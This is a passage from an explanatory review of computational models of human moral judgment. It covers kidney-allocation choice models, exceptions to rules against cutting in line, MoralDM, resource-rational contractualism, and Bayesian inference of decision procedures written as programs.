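When the second step is addition, the probability of choosing patient $x_1$ over patient $x_2$ is

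$$P(x_1 \text{ over } x_2) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_i \left[ h_i(x_1^{(i)}) - h_i(x_2^{(i)}) \right]\right),$$

where $x_1^{(i)}$ is the first patient's value for feature $i$, $h_i$ is the editing rule for that feature, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function such as the logistic function in Maya's case. If every editing rule just multiplies the number by a weight, this is the additive model again. The two-stage model still adds, but it allows other shapes where the additive model has straight lines.

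A weighted sum can give the same results as some procedures that don't involve addition. Suppose all the numbers are whole, and nobody has more than nine dependents or has waited more than nine years. Then a sum that gives 100 points for each year gained, 10 for each dependent and 1 for each year waited always favours the same patient as Ruth's priority order.

### The axioms behind the formula

Cousins and colleagues derive the formula from *axioms*, which are conditions on how likely a person is to choose each option. They think many people would endorse the first three.

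*Complementarity* is their name for the earlier requirement that presentation order make no difference. *Weak transitivity* means that we can work out how likely someone is to choose the first patient over the third if we know how likely they are to choose the first over the second and the second over the third. *Codomain span* requires that, for any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is a possible rival against whom the person would choose that patient with that probability.

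The *factoring theorem* shows that under these three conditions each patient has a single overall score, and the probability of choosing one patient over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose a person chooses the first patient over the second with probability 0.7, and the second over the third with the same probability. If $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the odds multiply. Each choice has odds of 7 to 3, so the odds of choosing the first patient over the third are 49 to 9, or a probability of about 0.84.

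A fourth condition, *noninteractive compositionality*, lets the overall score be written as the sum in the formula. Suppose we change only a patient's number of dependents, and separately change only the waiting time. If the person's responses to these two changes always determine their response to both together, then each feature has its own editing rule and the scores add up.

Priya breaks this condition. In the earlier example, she chose a parent over someone who had waited four years longer when either patient would gain 15 years, but not when either would gain only one. Cousins and colleagues therefore offer a weaker condition, which exempts a chosen set of features called the *context*. Each editing rule can then change with the patient's values for the context features:

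$$P(x_1 \text{ over } x_2) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_i \left[ h_{i,\,c(x_1)}(x_1^{(i)}) - h_{i,\,c(x_2)}(x_2^{(i)}) \right]\right),$$

where $c(x)$ stands for patient $x$'s values for those features. For Priya, the context is years of life gained. Suppose two dependents score 1.0 for a patient who would gain 15 years but 0.1 for a patient who would gain one, and each year waited always scores 0.1. The parent has waited 3 years and the other patient 7. With 15 years to gain, the parent leads by 1.3 to 0.7. With one year to gain, the parent trails by 0.4 to 0.7.

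Cousins and colleagues say that their axioms are weaker than those of classical choice theory and leave room for heuristics, but the axioms still exclude some heuristics. If every patient has a single score, choices can't reliably go round in a circle, as they do for someone who ignores small differences. Pure counting can also produce a circle. Suppose the first patient has two dependents, would gain 10 years and has waited 1 year; the second has no dependents, would gain 15 years and has waited 3; and the third has one dependent, would gain 5 years and has waited 6. Daniel would choose the second over the first, the first over the third, and the third over the second. A model of how Daniel actually decides would have to reproduce this circle.

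### How well the model predicts choices

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on two groups of people and on their five artificial decision-makers. The 15 people in the first group compared patients by dependents, decades of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day and past crimes. The 40 in the second group compared patients by elderly dependents, years of life gained, years waited, working hours and obesity. Each artificial decision-maker judged 1,000 pairs, using rules the researchers took from the interviews.

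The researchers required every editing rule to either always increase or always decrease, because they assumed each feature in these cases counts consistently for or against a patient. For real participants, they allowed one context feature and chose it for each person by trying every candidate on part of the training data. The average held-out accuracies were as follows.

| Model | 15 participants | 40 participants | 5 artificial decision-makers |
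|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Separate smooth curve for each feature, then a sum | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For the real participants, the two-stage model was no more accurate than a weighted sum in the first group and one percentage point more accurate in the second. Accuracy varied much more from person to person, with a standard deviation of about five or six points. On this evidence, someone who only wants to predict these people's choices could use the weighted sum.

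The cases give thresholds little chance to matter, so the result doesn't show that people seldom use them. In the first study, a patient had 0, 1 or 2 dependents. A weighted sum scores one dependent halfway between none and two, while a threshold treats one the same as two. The rules differ only on this middle value, and the difference changes the choice only when the patients are otherwise close. A study that included patients with five or six dependents would test the difference better.

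The four-point advantage on the artificial decision-makers shows that the method can pick up such rules when someone follows them, but not how common the rules are, because the researchers wrote them into the decision-makers. The model also learned these decision-makers' choices from fewer examples than its rivals needed, which would be useful where people don't have time to answer hundreds of questions. It beat the weighted sum and the neural network on all of the five decision-makers except the one that purely counts features, probably because no set of individual scores can fully reproduce such counting.

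### What the fitted rules reveal

The decision-maker that Cousins and colleagues call DM1 uses Nadia's three-point rule but adds a random number, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, to the difference between the patients' points. It would therefore choose B over A in the kidney case about 84 percent of the time, and no model could predict all its choices. The two-stage model predicted 76 percent of the choices, the weighted sum 74 percent and the decision tree 68 percent.

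More importantly, a reader could learn DM1's actual thresholds from the two-stage model, in which the score for dependents jumps between none and one and the score for waiting time rises for waits of more than six years. The weighted sum has a straight line for each feature, so a reader would learn that dependents and waiting time matter but not that DM1 has thresholds.

The two-stage model was 78 percent accurate for P4, a real participant in the first study, compared with 76 percent for the weighted sum and 70 percent for the decision tree. According to the fitted rules, dependents and drinking mattered most to P4, and past crimes hardly mattered. The number of dependents worked almost like a threshold, since the first dependent made a much larger difference than the second. Extra decades of life counted only for patients with no dependents. The weighted sum also showed which features mattered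 most and that crimes mattered little, but it did not show these last two patterns.

The two-percentage-point gap is weak evidence for these details, since the two-stage model's accuracy for P4 varied by about five points between random splits of the data. The details could also be partly due to chance, because the researchers chose the context feature by how well it fit P4's answers. They could compare the fitted rules with the true ones for DM1, but they had no independent account of how P4 decided.

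A further experiment could test the fitted rules by asking P4 to choose between two patients who both have two dependents, drink equally little and have no criminal record, but one would gain three decades of life and the other one decade. The fitted rules predict that P4 would be close to indifferent, whereas a weighted sum in which extra decades always count predicts that P4 would lean towards the patient who would gain more.

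## Moral rules and their exceptions

The procedures described so far compare options feature by feature. People also rely on rules, such as "do not cut in line", that settle most cases without any comparison. The simplest ways to model a rule are to add a fixed penalty for breaking it to a formula, as Agrawal and colleagues did for making the car swerve, or to write a program that removes every option that breaks it. Neither method accurately describes how people use the rule about cutting in line.

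In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) asked people about customers who skip the line at a deli. About 79 percent objected if the customer wanted to order a sandwich. Only 15 percent objected if the customer wanted a new spoon, and 11 percent if the customer was diabetic and urgently needed sugar. A strict prohibition on skipping the line would not match most people's judgments about the spoon or the sugar.

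If breaking the rule carried a fixed penalty, a large benefit should justify cutting in line more easily than a small one. But 69 percent objected to a customer who was extremely hungry after a 24-hour medical fast and presumably had more to gain than the customer without a spoon. Taking an order holds up the line longer than handing over a spoon, which may explain part of the difference. Delay doesn't explain everything, though, because 69 percent objected to a customer with a series of questions about next week's catering order, while only 12 percent objected to a technician with a series of questions about the broken oven.

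People recognise exceptions to moral rules that nobody has listed in advance, so a model cannot capture them all by adding a feature for each one. Logicians call a rule defeasible if it holds by default but can be overridden. Psychologists need to explain how people work out what overrides a rule.

### Three ways to find an exception

One possibility is that people compare outcomes. Handing over a spoon delays everyone in line by a few seconds and lets someone finish lunch, so breaking the rule does more good than harm.

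This method works poorly for acts that do harm only when many people do them. Someone who takes a shortcut across a lawn saves a minute and does no visible damage, but the grass would die if everyone who wanted the shortcut took it. *Universalization* means judging an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it, and it resembles Kant's test of whether a principle could be a law for everyone. Sydney Levine and others proposed it as a psychological mechanism in a 2020 paper, *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*.

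The result of universalization depends on how many people would want to do the same thing. Few customers need a new spoon at any moment, so letting all of them go to the front would barely slow the line. But nearly everyone in line wants to order food, so if that were a good enough reason to cut, there would be no line. Universalization can also distinguish the diabetic customer from the hungry one, because far fewer customers have medical emergencies than are hungry.

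People might instead ask what those affected would agree to, which is how *contractualist* theories in philosophy judge actions. When people can't consult the others, they may imagine what they would all agree to if they negotiated, which psychologists call *virtual bargaining*. Awad and colleagues give the example of taking coffee grounds from a coworker's desk, which may be fine if she would consent, knowing that she might want some of the taker's coffee another day. This test can give a different answer from comparing outcomes. If the coworker is running low and would refuse, taking her coffee is wrong by this test even if the taker would enjoy it more than she would.

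### The line-cutting study

Awad and colleagues wrote 25 scenarios to find out which of these considerations affect people's judgments. Twelve take place at the deli, seven in a line for a single bathroom and six at airport security. The scenarios differ in how long the person would delay the line, how much the person would gain, how much the people waiting would gain, and how likely the situation is to arise.

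The researchers recruited 407 people online in 2020 and assigned each to one of the three places. They report keeping 301 after an attention check, although the fractions in their appendix correspond to about 400. Participants said whether cutting was OK in each scenario and rated how it would affect the first, middle and last person in line, the person cutting, and everyone together, from −50 (a lot worse off) to +50 (a lot better off). They also judged what would happen if people were always allowed to cut for this reason, and how likely the situation was.

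The appendix doesn't make clear which answer its averages count, but they make sense only as the share of people who objected to cutting in line. On that reading, 14 percent objected when the person cutting the bathroom line was about to vomit, and 73 percent when the person had a friend at the front. At the airport, 41 percent objected when the traveller's flight left in 20 minutes, and 81 percent when it left in three hours. A rule with one built-in exception, such as "you may cut if you don't want the main service", forbids some cutting that most people accept and allows some that most people object to. The diabetic customer wants the main service, but most people let them cut. The researchers coded the catering customer as not wanting it, but most people object.

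Participants' ratings of what would happen if everyone did it correlated more strongly with their verdicts than any other rating did. Universalization predicts this, but people who already disapprove of a kind of cutting may also expect it to turn out badly. Half the participants gave their ratings first and half gave their verdicts first, and the verdicts did not differ significantly on any scenario. The researchers suggest that people make these evaluations when they decide, even if no one asks for them. But the result would be the same if people decided without the evaluations and produced the ratings only because the survey required them.

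Awad and colleagues also found that the rated benefit to the person cutting in line had no clear effect on verdicts, and they conclude that participants thought only about the burden on others. However, their test compared people who had judged the same scenario. If everyone agrees that the diabetic customer would benefit greatly, this comparison can't show whether that benefit is why they make an exception.

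#### From ratings to a verdict

To model the judgments, the researchers extended the *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, a diagram of preferences that depend on circumstances, such as preferring red wine to white only when there is meat. The extended version, the SEP-net, has three layers for the scenario, the person's evaluations of it, and the preference, which here is the verdict. Arrows run from the scenario to the evaluations and from the evaluations to the verdict. Another arrow runs directly from the scenario's location to the verdict, because people judged cutting in line at the airport differently from cutting elsewhere. The researchers treat the direct route as quick rule-following and the route through the evaluations as slower deliberation.

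The simpler of two fitted versions ends with a form of tallying, in which each rating counts as one vote. Suppose Lena is judging the oven technician and rates the effect on everyone at −5. Her rating counts as a vote for OK if most of the other people who rated this scenario between −20 and 0 on the same question said that cutting was OK. Five other ratings are turned into votes in the same way, but the model leaves out the benefit to the person cutting. The majority verdict wins, and a tie goes to the more common verdict for that place.

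The researchers split the data into five parts, tested models on each part after fitting them to the other four, and averaged the accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SEP-net with votes from lookup tables | 78.7% |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 78.7% |
| SEP-net with a small learned classifier for each vote | 78.3% |
| Random forest, another combination of trees | 76.5% |
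| Combination of 100 neural networks | 71.7% |
| Single support vector machine, a standard classifier | 71.2% |

Awad and colleagues say their model outperforms the alternatives, but its best version only ties with XGBoost. They also ran the standard methods on default settings. Always guessing "OK" would be right about 58 percent of the time, and guessing the more common verdict for each scenario would be right about 72 percent of the time. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing which scenario a person is judging, and the person's own ratings add about seven percentage points. The SEP-net's advantage over XGBoost is that a reader can check each vote.

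The fitted model has separate lookup tables for each of the 25 reasons, so it can't handle a new one. It also needs a person to supply the ratings. To recognise new exceptions, a model would need one set of rules for all reasons and a way to estimate the ratings from a description, perhaps using a language model.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people won't break a moral rule even when doing so would clearly do more good. Psychologists say these people have a *protected value*, or sacred value, that they refuse to trade against anything else. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes MoralDM, a program built to model such refusals.

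In one dilemma, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a second camp instead would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Most people leave the convoy on its course. A priority order with "save lives" at the top can't explain this choice, because diverting the convoy would save more lives. People seem to be following a rule against causing deaths themselves, which doesn't require them to minimise the number of deaths.

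Researchers first rewrite the dilemma in simplified English. A language system, with some human help, translates it into logical statements that describe the choice and what each option would cause. MoralDM then adds up the consequences. Redirecting the convoy saves 1,000 people and kills 100, for a total of 900, while doing nothing totals −900.

Next, the program checks for protected values and finds that redirecting the convoy would cause deaths. This makes it less sensitive to quantities, so it treats the two totals as close. The printed formula doesn't give this result, because the totals differ by 1,800 and it can class them as close only if they differ by at most 900. So the published description must be incomplete or mistaken, although the intended idea is clear.

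The program has three rules for choosing:

- If no protected value is involved, choose the higher total.
- If a protected value is involved but the totals are far apart, still choose the higher total.
- If a protected value is involved and the totals are close, choose the option that respects the value.

The third rule applies here, so MoralDM leaves the convoy alone.

Meanwhile, another part of the program looks for similar cases it has already solved. In one, moving road-safety funds would save 200 lives in one area but lose 50 in another, and MoralDM had decided not to move them. Both cases offer a choice between doing nothing and an action that saves many people but causes fewer deaths elsewhere. The program treats the totals as close in both, so it applies the earlier decision and recommends doing nothing. If the rules and the analogy disagree, MoralDM follows the rules. If only one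 of them gives an answer, it uses that answer.

MoralDM matched people's choices in all eight dilemmas of its first test. But according to Dehghani and colleagues, people chose the lower total every time, so a program that always did the same would also have had a perfect score.

In a second test, MoralDM matched people in 11 of 12 dilemmas. The rules alone were right in eight and gave no answer in four. One of the four was about Israeli settlements, and the program lacked the information that Israelis may treat land as a protected value. Analogies with other cases, including one about a nature preserve, supplied the right answer in three of the four. But the researchers had to code eight of the 12 dilemmas by hand because the language system couldn't translate them. Their coding choices may have made the analogies easier to find.

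Whether people reject a trade can depend on how the deaths are caused as well as how many there are. *MoralDM*, a companion paper by Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, describes a dilemma in which a bomb will kill nine people in a restaurant. People were more willing to throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest, than to throw one guest onto the bomb. Both actions save nine people and kill one, so no formula that uses only the totals can distinguish them. The MoralDM model therefore also adjusts its sensitivity to quantities according to whether an action is directed at the threat or at the victim. It matched people's choices in all four dilemmas of this kind.

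### When to follow the rule and when to think harder

MoralDM switches procedures when it detects a protected value. People might also switch according to how much effort a case deserves. Levine, Chater and Tenenbaum (2024) develop this idea into an agreement-based account of moral judgment in *Resource-rational contractualism*. *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the view that the best way to make a decision that affects others would be to bring everyone together to negotiate under ideal conditions. Since this is rarely possible, people use approximations that take less effort, such as imagining the negotiation, comparing outcomes or following a rule. They are *resource-rational* in that they choose among these by weighing the effort against the benefit of a better answer.

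On this theory, people should follow rules when little is at stake and put more effort into reasoning when a mistake would be serious. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *Resource-rational moral judgment* by changing the stakes in two stories. The 200 participants each read one version of one story, with 50 people per version.

In the first story, ten patients are waiting at an urgent care clinic, where the usual rule is to treat them in order of arrival. Their symptoms range from low to medium severity in one version and from medium to high in the other. In both versions, the sickest patient is worse off than the first in line by the same amount. In the second story, a stranger offers Hank either $50,000 or $5 million to paint his ten neighbours' front doors blue without asking them. Hank could share the money with the neighbours.

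Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it would be to follow the rule and to break it. The average ratings changed as predicted.

| Judgment | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient in line first | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Treat someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Turn the stranger away | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Accept the stranger's offer | 4.4 | 5.3 |

When the offer was $5 million, many participants also thought that Hank should give about half of it to the neighbours. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of virtual bargaining, because half is far more than the neighbours would need to repaint their doors. When the offer was $50,000, the suggested shares were more evenly spread, and many were small enough to be simple compensation.

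These results fit the theory, but people could have used the same procedure in both versions and reached different answers because the facts were different. Half of $50,000 gives each neighbour $2,500, while half of $5 million gives each $250,000. Someone who imagines the negotiation both times would be more confident that the neighbours would agree to the larger sum. The clinic results would also fit an explanation that doesn't involve effort, *threshold deontology*, which holds that one should keep to a rule until the consequences become bad enough.

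A better test would vary the effort directly, for instance by limiting the time people have to decide. Wu and colleagues recommend such experiments. Some earlier ones found that people pay less attention to consequences under time pressure or mental load, but others found no effect or the opposite effect.

Wu and colleagues asked three language models the same questions, 50 times each. GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern. At the clinic, its rating for treating someone other than the first patient rose from 3.4 to 4.8 as the stakes increased, but it always chose the first in line when asked whom the doctor should treat first. Mixtral 8x7B's ratings changed significantly only for accepting the stranger's offer, from 3.5 to 5.1, and its answer was almost always that Hank should give the neighbours nothing. GPT-3.5's ratings showed no significant effect of stakes, but it often failed the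 comprehension questions or declined to give a rating. All three models date from 2023 and were given only one wording of each story, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. It is also unclear why a language model should save effort as people do, since its computing limits are different.

*The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) questions whether effort determines which procedure people use, citing their preferences for certain kinds of judgment and the persistence of habitual responses as evidence that computational capacity alone doesn't explain the choice. Radkani and Saxe, in *Delegation to legitimate authority as a resource rational mechanism*, accept the general theory but add another low-effort strategy, leaving the decision to someone with legitimate authority. For example, if a traveller who is late for a flight asks an airport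 employee for permission to go ahead, nobody in the line has to work out whether the exception is fair.

People may also shift between a rule and a goal within a single decision. In *Making Human-Like Moral Decisions*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues modelled people finding a short route across a grid while avoiding forbidden squares and moves. At each moment, their model evaluates the possible moves against either the goal or the constraints, chosen at random with fixed probabilities, and its preferences build up until it selects a move. Its routes were closer to human routes than those of a model that used a weighted average of the goal and the constraints. This suggests that even when people trade a rule off against a goal, a fixed weight on each may describe the process poorly, although avoiding squares on a grid differs greatly from most moral choices.

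### What to spend the effort on

The experiment on stakes treats effort as a single quantity. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal and colleagues add that a person must also divide it between breadth and depth, because a fixed budget limits the two together. In their simplest cost model,

$$\alpha b + \beta b H^{p} \leq B,$$

where $b$ is the breadth, counted in parties and connections the person keeps track of, $H$ is the depth, counted in steps ahead, and $B$ is the budget. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the costs, and $p$, which is at least 1, controls how quickly looking further ahead becomes expensive. If all three constants equal 1 and the budget is 60, someone who tracks 10 parties and connections can look 5 steps ahead. Someone who tracks 20 can look only 2 steps ahead.

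Kanwal and colleagues treat the main ethical theories as different ways of using limited effort. Adding up everyone's welfare uses it mostly to consider many people. Under their version of contractualism, a person considers only a few people but follows the consequences for each of them a long way, then judges an option by whoever fares worst. Rules save effort by removing options before anyone has to compare their consequences.

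The worked example concerns an online community with two extremists, two moderates and a person who connects them. A moderator can sanction only the extremists or sanction the connector as well. Sanctioning all three works better over two steps, but sanctioning only the extremists works better over ten, because the sanctions cause resentment that fades slowly, and the backlash eventually outweighs the early gains. A moderator who groups the connector with the extremists can't choose to sanction only the extremists, however far ahead they look. The rule "Do not cut in line" has a similar drawback if it groups the diabetic customer with everyone else who wants food.

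The example is invented, and showing whether people trade breadth against depth in this way would require data on their judgments. What the framework counts as a mistake also depends on its standard. Kanwal and colleagues compare each shortcut with an ideal reasoner who maximises total welfare over time, whereas Levine and colleagues take the ideal to be an agreement among everyone affected. If welfare is measured in lives, leaving the food convoy on its course is a mistake by the first standard, though perhaps an understandable one for someone who relies on a rule. By the second standard, it could be the right choice if the 100 people in the first camp could reasonably refuse to give up their food.

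## How a program is inferred from a person's choices

Fitting a weighted sum to someone's choices assumes that the person adds up considerations, as Maya does. The researcher can then use the choices to find the weights, but not to test whether the person adds at all. A researcher who writes sums, thresholds, priority orders and exceptions in one formal language can compare them on the same choices, and so learn the form of the procedure as well as its numerical values.

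### A small language for the kidney task

A domain-specific language is a small programming language whose building blocks suit one kind of task. An invented one for choosing between two kidney patients might allow three kinds of line:

```
prefer SCORE
if both FEATURE >= NUMBER: prefer SCORE
if the patients are exactly (...) and (...): choose one of them
```

Each line of a program is a *clause*, and a person or a computer works through the clauses from the top. A `prefer` clause gives the kidney to the patient with the higher score, or passes the case to the next clause if the scores are equal. If no clause selects a patient, a coin toss decides who gets the kidney.

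The simplest score is a feature, such as `years_waited`. For a threshold, `reaches(dependents, 1)` scores 1 for a patient with at least one dependent and 0 for anyone else. For counting, `beats(years_gained)` scores 1 for the patient who would gain more years, however small the difference. A programmer can also multiply scores by weights and add the results.

If all waits are in whole years, Nadia's three-point rule needs one clause:

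```
prefer beats(years_gained) + reaches(dependents, 1) + reaches(years_waited, 7)
```

Two clauses reproduce the choices of Priya, who put dependents ahead of waiting time only when the patients had many years to gain:

```
if both years_gained >= 5: prefer dependents
prefer years_waited
```

Ruth's priority order takes three `prefer` clauses, one for each feature, and Maya's weighted sum takes only one. A programmer writes an exception by putting a clause above the rule it overrides. One can read Priya's program as a rule about waiting time, with an exception for patients who would live long enough for their dependents to matter.

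### Scoring the candidates

Suppose Omar has chosen between ten pairs of patients, and a researcher wants to infer his procedure. She collects candidate programs, runs each one on the ten pairs and counts how many of Omar's choices it reproduces. She then gives each program a share of her confidence by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{program} \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(\text{choices} \mid \text{program}) \times P(\text{program}).$$

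The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of the program once she has seen the choices. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so she multiplies the two terms on the right for each candidate program and then scales the results so they add up to 100 percent.

The first term on the right is the *likelihood*, the probability that someone who follows the program would make these choices. People make slips, so the researcher assumes that Omar departs from his procedure with a small probability $\varepsilon$ on each choice. If the program reproduces $m$ of $n$ choices, the likelihood is $(1-\varepsilon)^m \varepsilon^{\,n-m}$. The other term is the *prior*, the probability the researcher gives the program before seeing any choices. Researchers often favour short programs by halving the prior for each additional clause, which makes it proportional to $2^{-L}$ for a program with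 $L$ clauses.

She considers three candidates. One is Ruth's program, which reproduces eight of Omar's choices. It fails when Omar chooses a parent who would gain 14 years over someone without dependents who would gain 18. It also fails when he chooses a patient who has waited 12 years and would gain 6 over one who has waited 2 years and would gain 9. Another candidate puts two exceptions above Ruth's three clauses and reproduces all ten choices:

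```
prefer reaches(years_waited, 10)
if both years_gained >= 10: prefer reaches(dependents, 1)
prefer years_gained
prefer dependents
prefer years_waited
```

The last candidate is a lookup table with one clause for each pair, listing the exact patients and Omar's answer. It also reproduces all ten answers. The calculation below uses an error rate of 0.1.

| Program | Clauses | Choices matched | Likelihood | Prior | Posterior |
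|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's program | 3 | 8 of 10 | $0.9^8 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.0043$ | 1/8 | 4.6% |
| Ruth's program with exceptions | 5 | 10 of 10 | $0.9^{10} \approx 0.349$ | 1/32 | 92.5% |
| Lookup table | 10 | 10 of 10 | $0.9^{10} \approx 0.349$ | 1/1,024 | 2.9% |

The program with exceptions and the lookup table match the same choices, so their likelihoods are equal, but the prior favours the program with exceptions by a factor of 32. The prior favours Ruth's shorter program over the one with exceptions by a factor of 4. However, the shorter program misses two choices, and each miss divides its likelihood by 9, which reduces it by a factor of 81 in total.

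A new clause therefore makes a program more probable if it corrects even one choice, since it halves the prior but multiplies the likelihood by nine. This result depends on the error rate the researcher assumes. If she assumed that Omar slips 30 percent of the time, she could more easily attribute the two misses to carelessness, and the probability of Ruth's program would rise to about 42 percent. If she assumed that he never slips, it would fall to zero. The inconsistency that Boerstler and colleagues measured suggests that an error rate of 0.1 is reasonable for hard cases. It is probably too high for easy ones, and a single error rate ignores the difference.

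The percentages also depend on which programs are on the list. If neither exception affects the other eight choices, a four-clause program with only one of the exceptions matches nine choices. Adding both such programs to the list reduces the five-clause program's share from 92.5 to about 66 percent. A posterior of 92.5 percent therefore means only that a program did much better than the others on the list.

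To predict a new choice, the researcher lets all the candidates vote, in proportion to their posteriors. In the original kidney case, Ruth's program selects patient A, who would gain more years, and the program with exceptions selects patient B, who has dependents. The lookup table has no entry for this pair and leaves it to a coin toss. Allowing for slips, the probability that Omar chooses B is

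$$0.925(0.9) + 0.046(0.1) + 0.029(0.5) \approx 0.85.$$

The most probable program alone would give 0.90. The weighted set gives a slightly less confident prediction because it accounts for uncertainty about which program is right.

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of scoring to predict the next actions of people and artificial agents in simulated environments. When more than two actions are possible, they divide the error probability equally among those that the program doesn't predict. They keep only the most probable programs for the vote, which saves computing time.

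The method assumes that one program produced all the choices. People may change how they decide during an experiment, especially if they see the consequences of their choices. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025), 2,328 participants faced a series of dilemmas in which following a moral rule and comparing costs and benefits led to different choices. Participants saw the consequences of each choice before the next dilemma. Over 13 choices, they moved towards whichever strategy had produced better consequences. A single program fitted to such a series would describe a mixture of the person's earlier and later procedures, unless the language had clauses that refer to past outcomes. This problem is probably smaller in studies of kidney allocation, which usually don't show participants the outcomes.

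### Why shorter programs start ahead

A length penalty guards against lookup tables, which match every observed choice but can't predict new ones. Jha and colleagues also justify the penalty with Ray Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference, in which shorter programs start with higher probabilities. The total expected error of the resulting predictions stays below a limit set by the length of the shortest program that could have generated the data. So if the process behind someone's behaviour is simple, a learner who favours short programs will soon predict it well.

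This is a reason to expect good predictions, but it doesn't show whether people's moral procedures are short. A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. If the kidney language had a single building block for "the patient has dependents and would live long enough to raise them", a program that used it would be one clause shorter and have twice the prior probability, although the procedure would be the same.

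Researchers can instead estimate the prior from people. Ellis did this with a game in which people see a few numbers, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and rate how likely other numbers are to follow the same hidden rule. He adjusted the prior until the model's predictions matched the average ratings of eight participants as closely as possible, leaving out each rating he was about to predict. The adjusted prior fitted the ratings much more closely than one taken directly from a language model. The fit was significantly worse when he expressed the candidate rules in Python code instead of English, even after he adjusted the Python prior to human ratings. At least in this task, the rules people find natural seem to be those that are natural to say in English, which may not be the ones with the shortest code. Estimating a prior for moral procedures this way would require similar data on moral cases.

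### Finding programs worth scoring

The simplest search is *exhaustive enumeration*, which lists every program in the language from the shortest up and scores each one. It doesn't skip any programs, so if it finds no three-clause program that matches all ten of Omar's choices, no such program exists.

The number of programs grows very quickly with their length. Suppose each of the three features in the kidney language has ten possible thresholds. A clause that prefers a single feature or a single threshold can take 33 forms. Each form can stand alone or follow any of 30 conditions, such as `if both years_gained >= 10`, which makes 1,023 possible clauses, not counting those that use weighted sums, counts or exact pairs. There are about a billion programs with three clauses and about $10^{15}$ with five. A computer that tested a million programs a second would take 18 minutes to test the three-clause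 programs, 13 days to test the four-clause programs, and 35 years to test the five-clause programs, which include the best candidate for Omar. A good search skips the many programs that are duplicates in effect, but longer programs still become too numerous to test.

*Inductive logic programming* uses the logical relations between rules to avoid testing most of them. The learner receives background facts, examples that the rules should cover and examples that they shouldn't. Suppose it starts with the rule "choose X over Y if X has dependents and Y has none". Omar once decided against a parent who would have gained only four years, so the rule is too general, and the learner adds the condition "and both would gain at least ten years". Adding a condition never makes a rule cover more cases. So if a rule fails to cover an example that it should, the learner can skip every version of that rule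 with more conditions.

In its basic form, this method looks for rules that agree with every example, so one slip by Omar could eliminate the procedure he uses. Some versions tolerate errors by balancing how well a rule fits the examples against how long it is, as Bayesian scoring does, but they can't discard rules as freely. The researcher still has to supply the features and conditions that the learner uses to build rules.

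A more recent approach uses a language model to read the choices and write candidate programs. Jha and colleagues optionally have the model describe the observed behaviour in words, then ask it for many short Python programs that would explain that behaviour. Python can express any procedure a computer can carry out, so the candidates aren't limited in advance to what a small language can express. The language model only proposes programs, and the scoring works as it did for Omar.

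In Ellis's number game, good suggestions greatly reduced the number of rules a model had to consider. A model hand-written for the game considered over 5,000 possible rules. DreamCoder, a program-learning system that starts with a small language and trains a neural network to guide its search, considered 10,000 for each set of examples. Ellis's model used only 50 to 100 rules from a language model and matched people's ratings better than DreamCoder did. The match was poor when the language model proposed rules without seeing the examples, because there are too many possible rules to find the right ones by guessing.

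A language model proposes some rules far more often than others, and the standard statistical correction requires knowing how probable each proposal was. The most powerful models available to Ellis didn't provide these probabilities, so he removed duplicates and weighted each remaining rule by its prior and likelihood alone, which is an approximation. In moral cases, a language model's training may also bias its proposals. It was trained on a lot of text about how people think kidneys should be allocated, and would probably suggest putting parents or younger patients first whether or not Omar's choices supported such a rule. If Omar decides in an unusual way, the model may never propose his procedure, and the scoring can't recover it because it only compares rules that were proposed.

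The building blocks of a small language impose a similar limit. The kidney language has no building block for ignoring small differences, so no short program in it can describe a version of Ruth who ignores differences of up to ten years of life. The search would return some other program that matches most of her choices, or a long list of exact pairs, and the output would not show that a building block was missing. Likewise, if the researcher never coded the patients' ages, a person who favours the young may look like someone who cares about years gained.

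Adding building blocks makes the search harder. A fourth feature with ten thresholds would multiply the number of five-clause programs in the earlier count by 17. Ellis explains that a domain-specific language therefore has to stay small enough for the calculation to be feasible. DreamCoder eases the problem by adding new building blocks to its language as it learns, but Ellis notes that it still can't handle general-purpose programming languages.

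### Learning a moral rule from examples

Omar's choices give a researcher evidence about a procedure Omar already has. Someone learning a community's moral rules faces a related problem, because people rarely state how far a rule extends. Suppose a child notices that an adult objects whenever someone drops litter. The rule might forbid only dropping litter, or it might also forbid walking past litter that someone else dropped. Nichols, in *Rational rules*, calls a rule *act-based* if it prohibits producing an outcome but not allowing it to happen or continue. Most people assume that moral rules are act-based without being told. Some psychologists attribute this to emotion and others to an innate moral grammar.

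*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people infer moral rules from examples using a Bayesian principle called the *size principle*. Under this principle, if two hypotheses fit the evidence and one allows only some of the outcomes the other allows, the narrower one is more probable, other things being equal. *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates this with a friend who picks one of several dice, with between 6 and 10 sides, and rolls it 12 times, getting a number below 6 every time. Any of the dice could have produced these results, but a ten-sided die would probably have shown a higher number by then. Each result is 10/6 times as probable with a six-sided die as with a ten-sided one, so after 12 rolls the evidence favours the six-sided die by a factor of about 460.

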